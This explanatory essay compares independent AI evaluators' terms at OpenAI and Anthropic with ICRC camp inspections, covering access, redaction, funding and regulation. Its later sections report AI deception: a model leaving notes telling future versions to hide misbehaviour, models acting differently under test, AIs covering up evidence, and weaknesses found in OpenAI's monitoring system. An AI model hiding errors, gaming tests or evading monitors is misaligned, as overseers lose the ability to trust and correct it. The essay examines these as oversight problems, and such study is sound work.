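On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. It promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", in an announcement that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Each has its own task:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
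- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has provisionally agreed to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study models' internal computations to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. It will test four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. To test them, Apollo gets relevant code and data, records of the models' reasoning and rewards during training, and the chance to question checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training.

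OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

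METR will set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has selected. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand, and in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual assessors. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

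He is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors, but he argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Mother Jones makes the same complaint more sharply, and discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and says more embedded work will follow. Apollo also wants employee-level access eventually, and describes the pilot as an ambitious first step towards it.

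OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page agreement in late September. It is voluntary, although Trump calls it "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but Reuters reports that the accord does not say how to carry it out. The companies and the assessors they choose therefore have to agree on access, duration, interviews, publication and redaction.

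### The terms beside those of a camp visit

The table compares the two AI arrangements with the clearest published terms to an ICRC visit to prisoners of war.

| | ICRC visit to a camp | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents | The captor, usually by signing a treaty before the war | Anthropic, by contract | OpenAI, by contract |
| Who chooses the inspectors | The ICRC, with the captor's approval | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo |
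| What they may see | Every place where prisoners may be | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exceptions | Material relevant to four claims, for agreed models and periods |
| Private interviews | With prisoners whom the delegates choose | Staff may speak to METR much as they would to a colleague | Only with staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Repeat visits | As often as necessary | A continuing presence, with no end date reported | One stay of four months |
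| Who publishes | Normally nobody, since the report goes to the captor in confidence | METR, after redactions in fixed categories | Apollo, after redactions of confidential information |
| Who can act on the findings | The captor's superiors, then other governments and the public | Managers, then regulators, courts, investors and customers | The same groups |

The evaluators have more time than camp delegates and publish more of their findings. The SS kept up appearances at Theresienstadt for eight hours, but doing so for four months would have been much harder. A company can also expect customers and investors to read what the evaluators publish, whereas most ICRC reports never reach the public.

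Camp delegates have better terms than AI auditors on where they may look. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's terms excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack. A company that sets the scope of an investigation this way can keep inspectors away from a problem without staging anything.

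John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gives an example of what an assessor can miss when an audit's scope is narrow. A model may pass a test of whether it resists being shut down because the company trained it to pass that particular test. Steidley says an assessor can find this out only by looking at the training data and test logs. An assessor who sees only the test result, like Rossel when he admired the newly planted roses, may be seeing something prepared for the inspection.

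Evaluators could use a complete list of a company's models and training runs much as ICRC delegates use their list of detainees. Under the OpenAI agreements, Apollo will examine agreed models and METR will examine one selected run, so neither would necessarily learn about a troubling model elsewhere in the company.

Interviews also differ, because delegates talk mainly to prisoners while evaluators talk to the company's staff, whose position is closer to that of the guards. An employee may keep quiet about a suppressed test result because the company pays her salary. In September evaluators published a letter asking for protection from retaliation, broad access and control of their own findings. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. On 14 October METR separately proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff.

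One of Reuters' sources said the companies and evaluators had discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work to prevent leaks. These employees would be like the guards that the 1929 Convention allowed captors to keep in the room.

The rule about confirming what employees say has a sensible purpose, because an employee can be mistaken or reveal a real trade secret. But Apollo has to get OpenAI's permission to pass on what an employee has told it, whereas the ICRC gets permission from the prisoner it spoke to.

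### The fight over publication

In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that reports would expose trade secrets, or that an evaluator would take what they had learned to a rival. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

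Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they had a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It does redact confidential information, but says evaluators can disclose whether it made major cuts. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

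The fear of leaks has some basis. In August, METR reported two security incidents of its own in its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a company could reasonably hesitate to give its most valuable secrets to a small nonprofit that attackers have already targeted.

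### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

On 5 November METR published a report on whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Its staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic employees and had access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Anthropic describes this project as separate from the work of its embedded evaluators, and the project was negotiated on different terms.

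METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use, but was unsure about that figure too.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR says that the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal. For example, METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check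 the reasoning.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an exact account of what was causing the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. He said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions.

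McCandlish's safety argument has some merit, since a warning about rapid progress could speed that progress up. But a paragraph that is dangerous to publish may also be embarrassing or valuable to the company, and outsiders can't tell which of these was the reason for cutting it. A second evaluator with access to the full text could check the cuts without making the removed text public.

METR did publish one criticism of Anthropic. After comparing the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, it said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic was then preparing what could be the largest stock market flotation ever. Investors could therefore read METR's criticism before deciding what the company was worth,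 whereas few prison commandants have faced such an attentive audience.

The report's effect on Anthropic's conduct is less clear. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against that policy and take new safety and security measures. It is hard to know how many of those measures Anthropic would have taken anyway.

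### The price of another invitation

METR was unusually frank about the pressure on it in its August report on the Hugging Face attack. In a footnote, METR says its investigators knew their work might discourage AI companies from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this concern affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They still stand by its substantive claims, and say that, apart from the cuts the report mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

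METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the published report, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report argued against calling it independent at all. OpenAI could remove passages it disliked, and if METR displeased it, OpenAI could also end METR's free access to its models or leave METR out of the next investigation. METR's defenders can answer that the investigators got more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and a less accommodating team might have got none.

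The ICRC makes a similar trade, but captors know roughly when it will speak out. Evaluators could likewise announce what would make them withdraw or go public. If several agreed on the same conditions, a company would gain less by replacing a difficult evaluator with a compliant one.

Auditors could also report on several companies at once, so that a company that dropped out after an unfavourable report would stand out among its competitors. METR did this in a pilot last spring. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the agreements did not let the companies approve the industry-wide report.

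### Money and independence

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though METR's *Featured Research* says that companies give it access to their models and free tokens to use them. Donations and some public money fund its work. During the Hugging Face investigation, it used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. METR could manage without these credits, which were worth less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments it had raised over six months by August. But it couldn't study OpenAI's unreleased models without OpenAI's permission, which no donor can provide.

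Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A neutral state in wartime had some protection from this pressure because its diplomats had other business with the captor, but most evaluators have no comparable leverage.

Anthropic said in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have also each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Accenture has plenty of other business, but one part of it would be inspecting a company with which the firm had a very large joint project.

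This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own standard, under which evaluators of its most advanced models should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Critics of private auditors compare the problem to conflicts of interest in accountancy, and some think only state regulation can solve it.

However, Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, says independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, and it has a reputation with other clients to protect. But the size of the joint project still gives it a reason to avoid a quarrel. Publishing the terms of both relationships would help outsiders judge how serious the conflict is.

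OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good by not selling. The refusal reflects well on Goodfire's motives, but an assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a company it inspects if that company might one day buy it.

### Laws that replace consent

The European Commission has been able to override a company's refusal to give access since August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and require access to a model, including its source code. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are meant for checking compliance and investigating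 serious risks, and they don't put a permanent inspector inside every company.

American law relies more on the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to disclose how much they have used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to give any evaluators access. Illinois will require audits from 2028. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the earlier rate, the 13 months from December 2026 to January 2028 will bring as much progress as 26 months did before.

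States can also sue after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development before safety and accountability. California will have to prove these allegations. In such a suit, a court can order a company to hand over documents and make its employees testify under oath, which no evaluator can do.

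Lawsuits may also make voluntary inspection harder. AI evaluators have no general right like the ICRC's to keep confidential information out of court, so a company that expects to be sued may not want evaluators to write down what they find. This is a good reason to make audits compulsory, because companies could then no longer protect themselves by refusing access. The law would also need to protect employees who talk to auditors, or the auditors might learn very little.

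### If the AI had to be restrained

The evaluators' access would still help if the danger came from the AI. Saved checkpoints are particularly useful because evaluators can compare an AI with earlier versions of itself. As long as the AI can't reach the stored copies, it can't alter them before the evaluators arrive.

Talking to the company's staff would help less, since the AI may have deceived them too. Apollo's four claims suit this problem better because they all concern what the models do or how anyone would know. There is already some reason to check, as OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them.

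Two of Apollo's claims depend on reliable records of what models have done and thought. METR warned in October that AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and it wants companies to protect their recording tools as carefully as any other critical security system. Later that month it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI can fix these, but if two people could find them in three weeks, a superhuman AGI would probably find others that neither they nor OpenAI had noticed.

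A long stay would help evaluators notice gradual changes, such as an AI getting better at recognising tests, but Apollo's four months would cover only part of a model's development and use. At the contested stage, evaluators would need to be present whenever the company trained or used a powerful model, because the AI might behave well only until they left.

An audit shows a company's managers what they must fix, but publishing it in full could also help an AI learn how evaluators catch AIs. Evaluators would therefore need to keep some methods secret from the AI, even if the company had no trade secrets to protect. This would be difficult in a company whose AI writes much of its software and can search its files. The need for secrecy would also give companies another respectable reason to redact audits, which makes a second evaluator with access to the full text more important.

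Most of the penalties would fall on the company. If customers left or a court imposed a fine, Anthropic might pause training or switch a model off. This would restrain the AI because its developers still controlled it. An AI that cared about continuing to operate might behave better to avoid this, or might hide its behaviour more carefully.

An evaluator could help most by warning people that the developers were about to lose that control. METR's November report, which tried to measure how quickly AI was speeding up its own development, is an early attempt at part of this. The investigation took 11 weeks and publication took another week, which is quick for an audit but might be too slow if progress accelerated sharply. If an AI took control of the computers, Anthropic could no longer give METR the access it had promised, and fining Anthropic for the breach would not restrain the AI.
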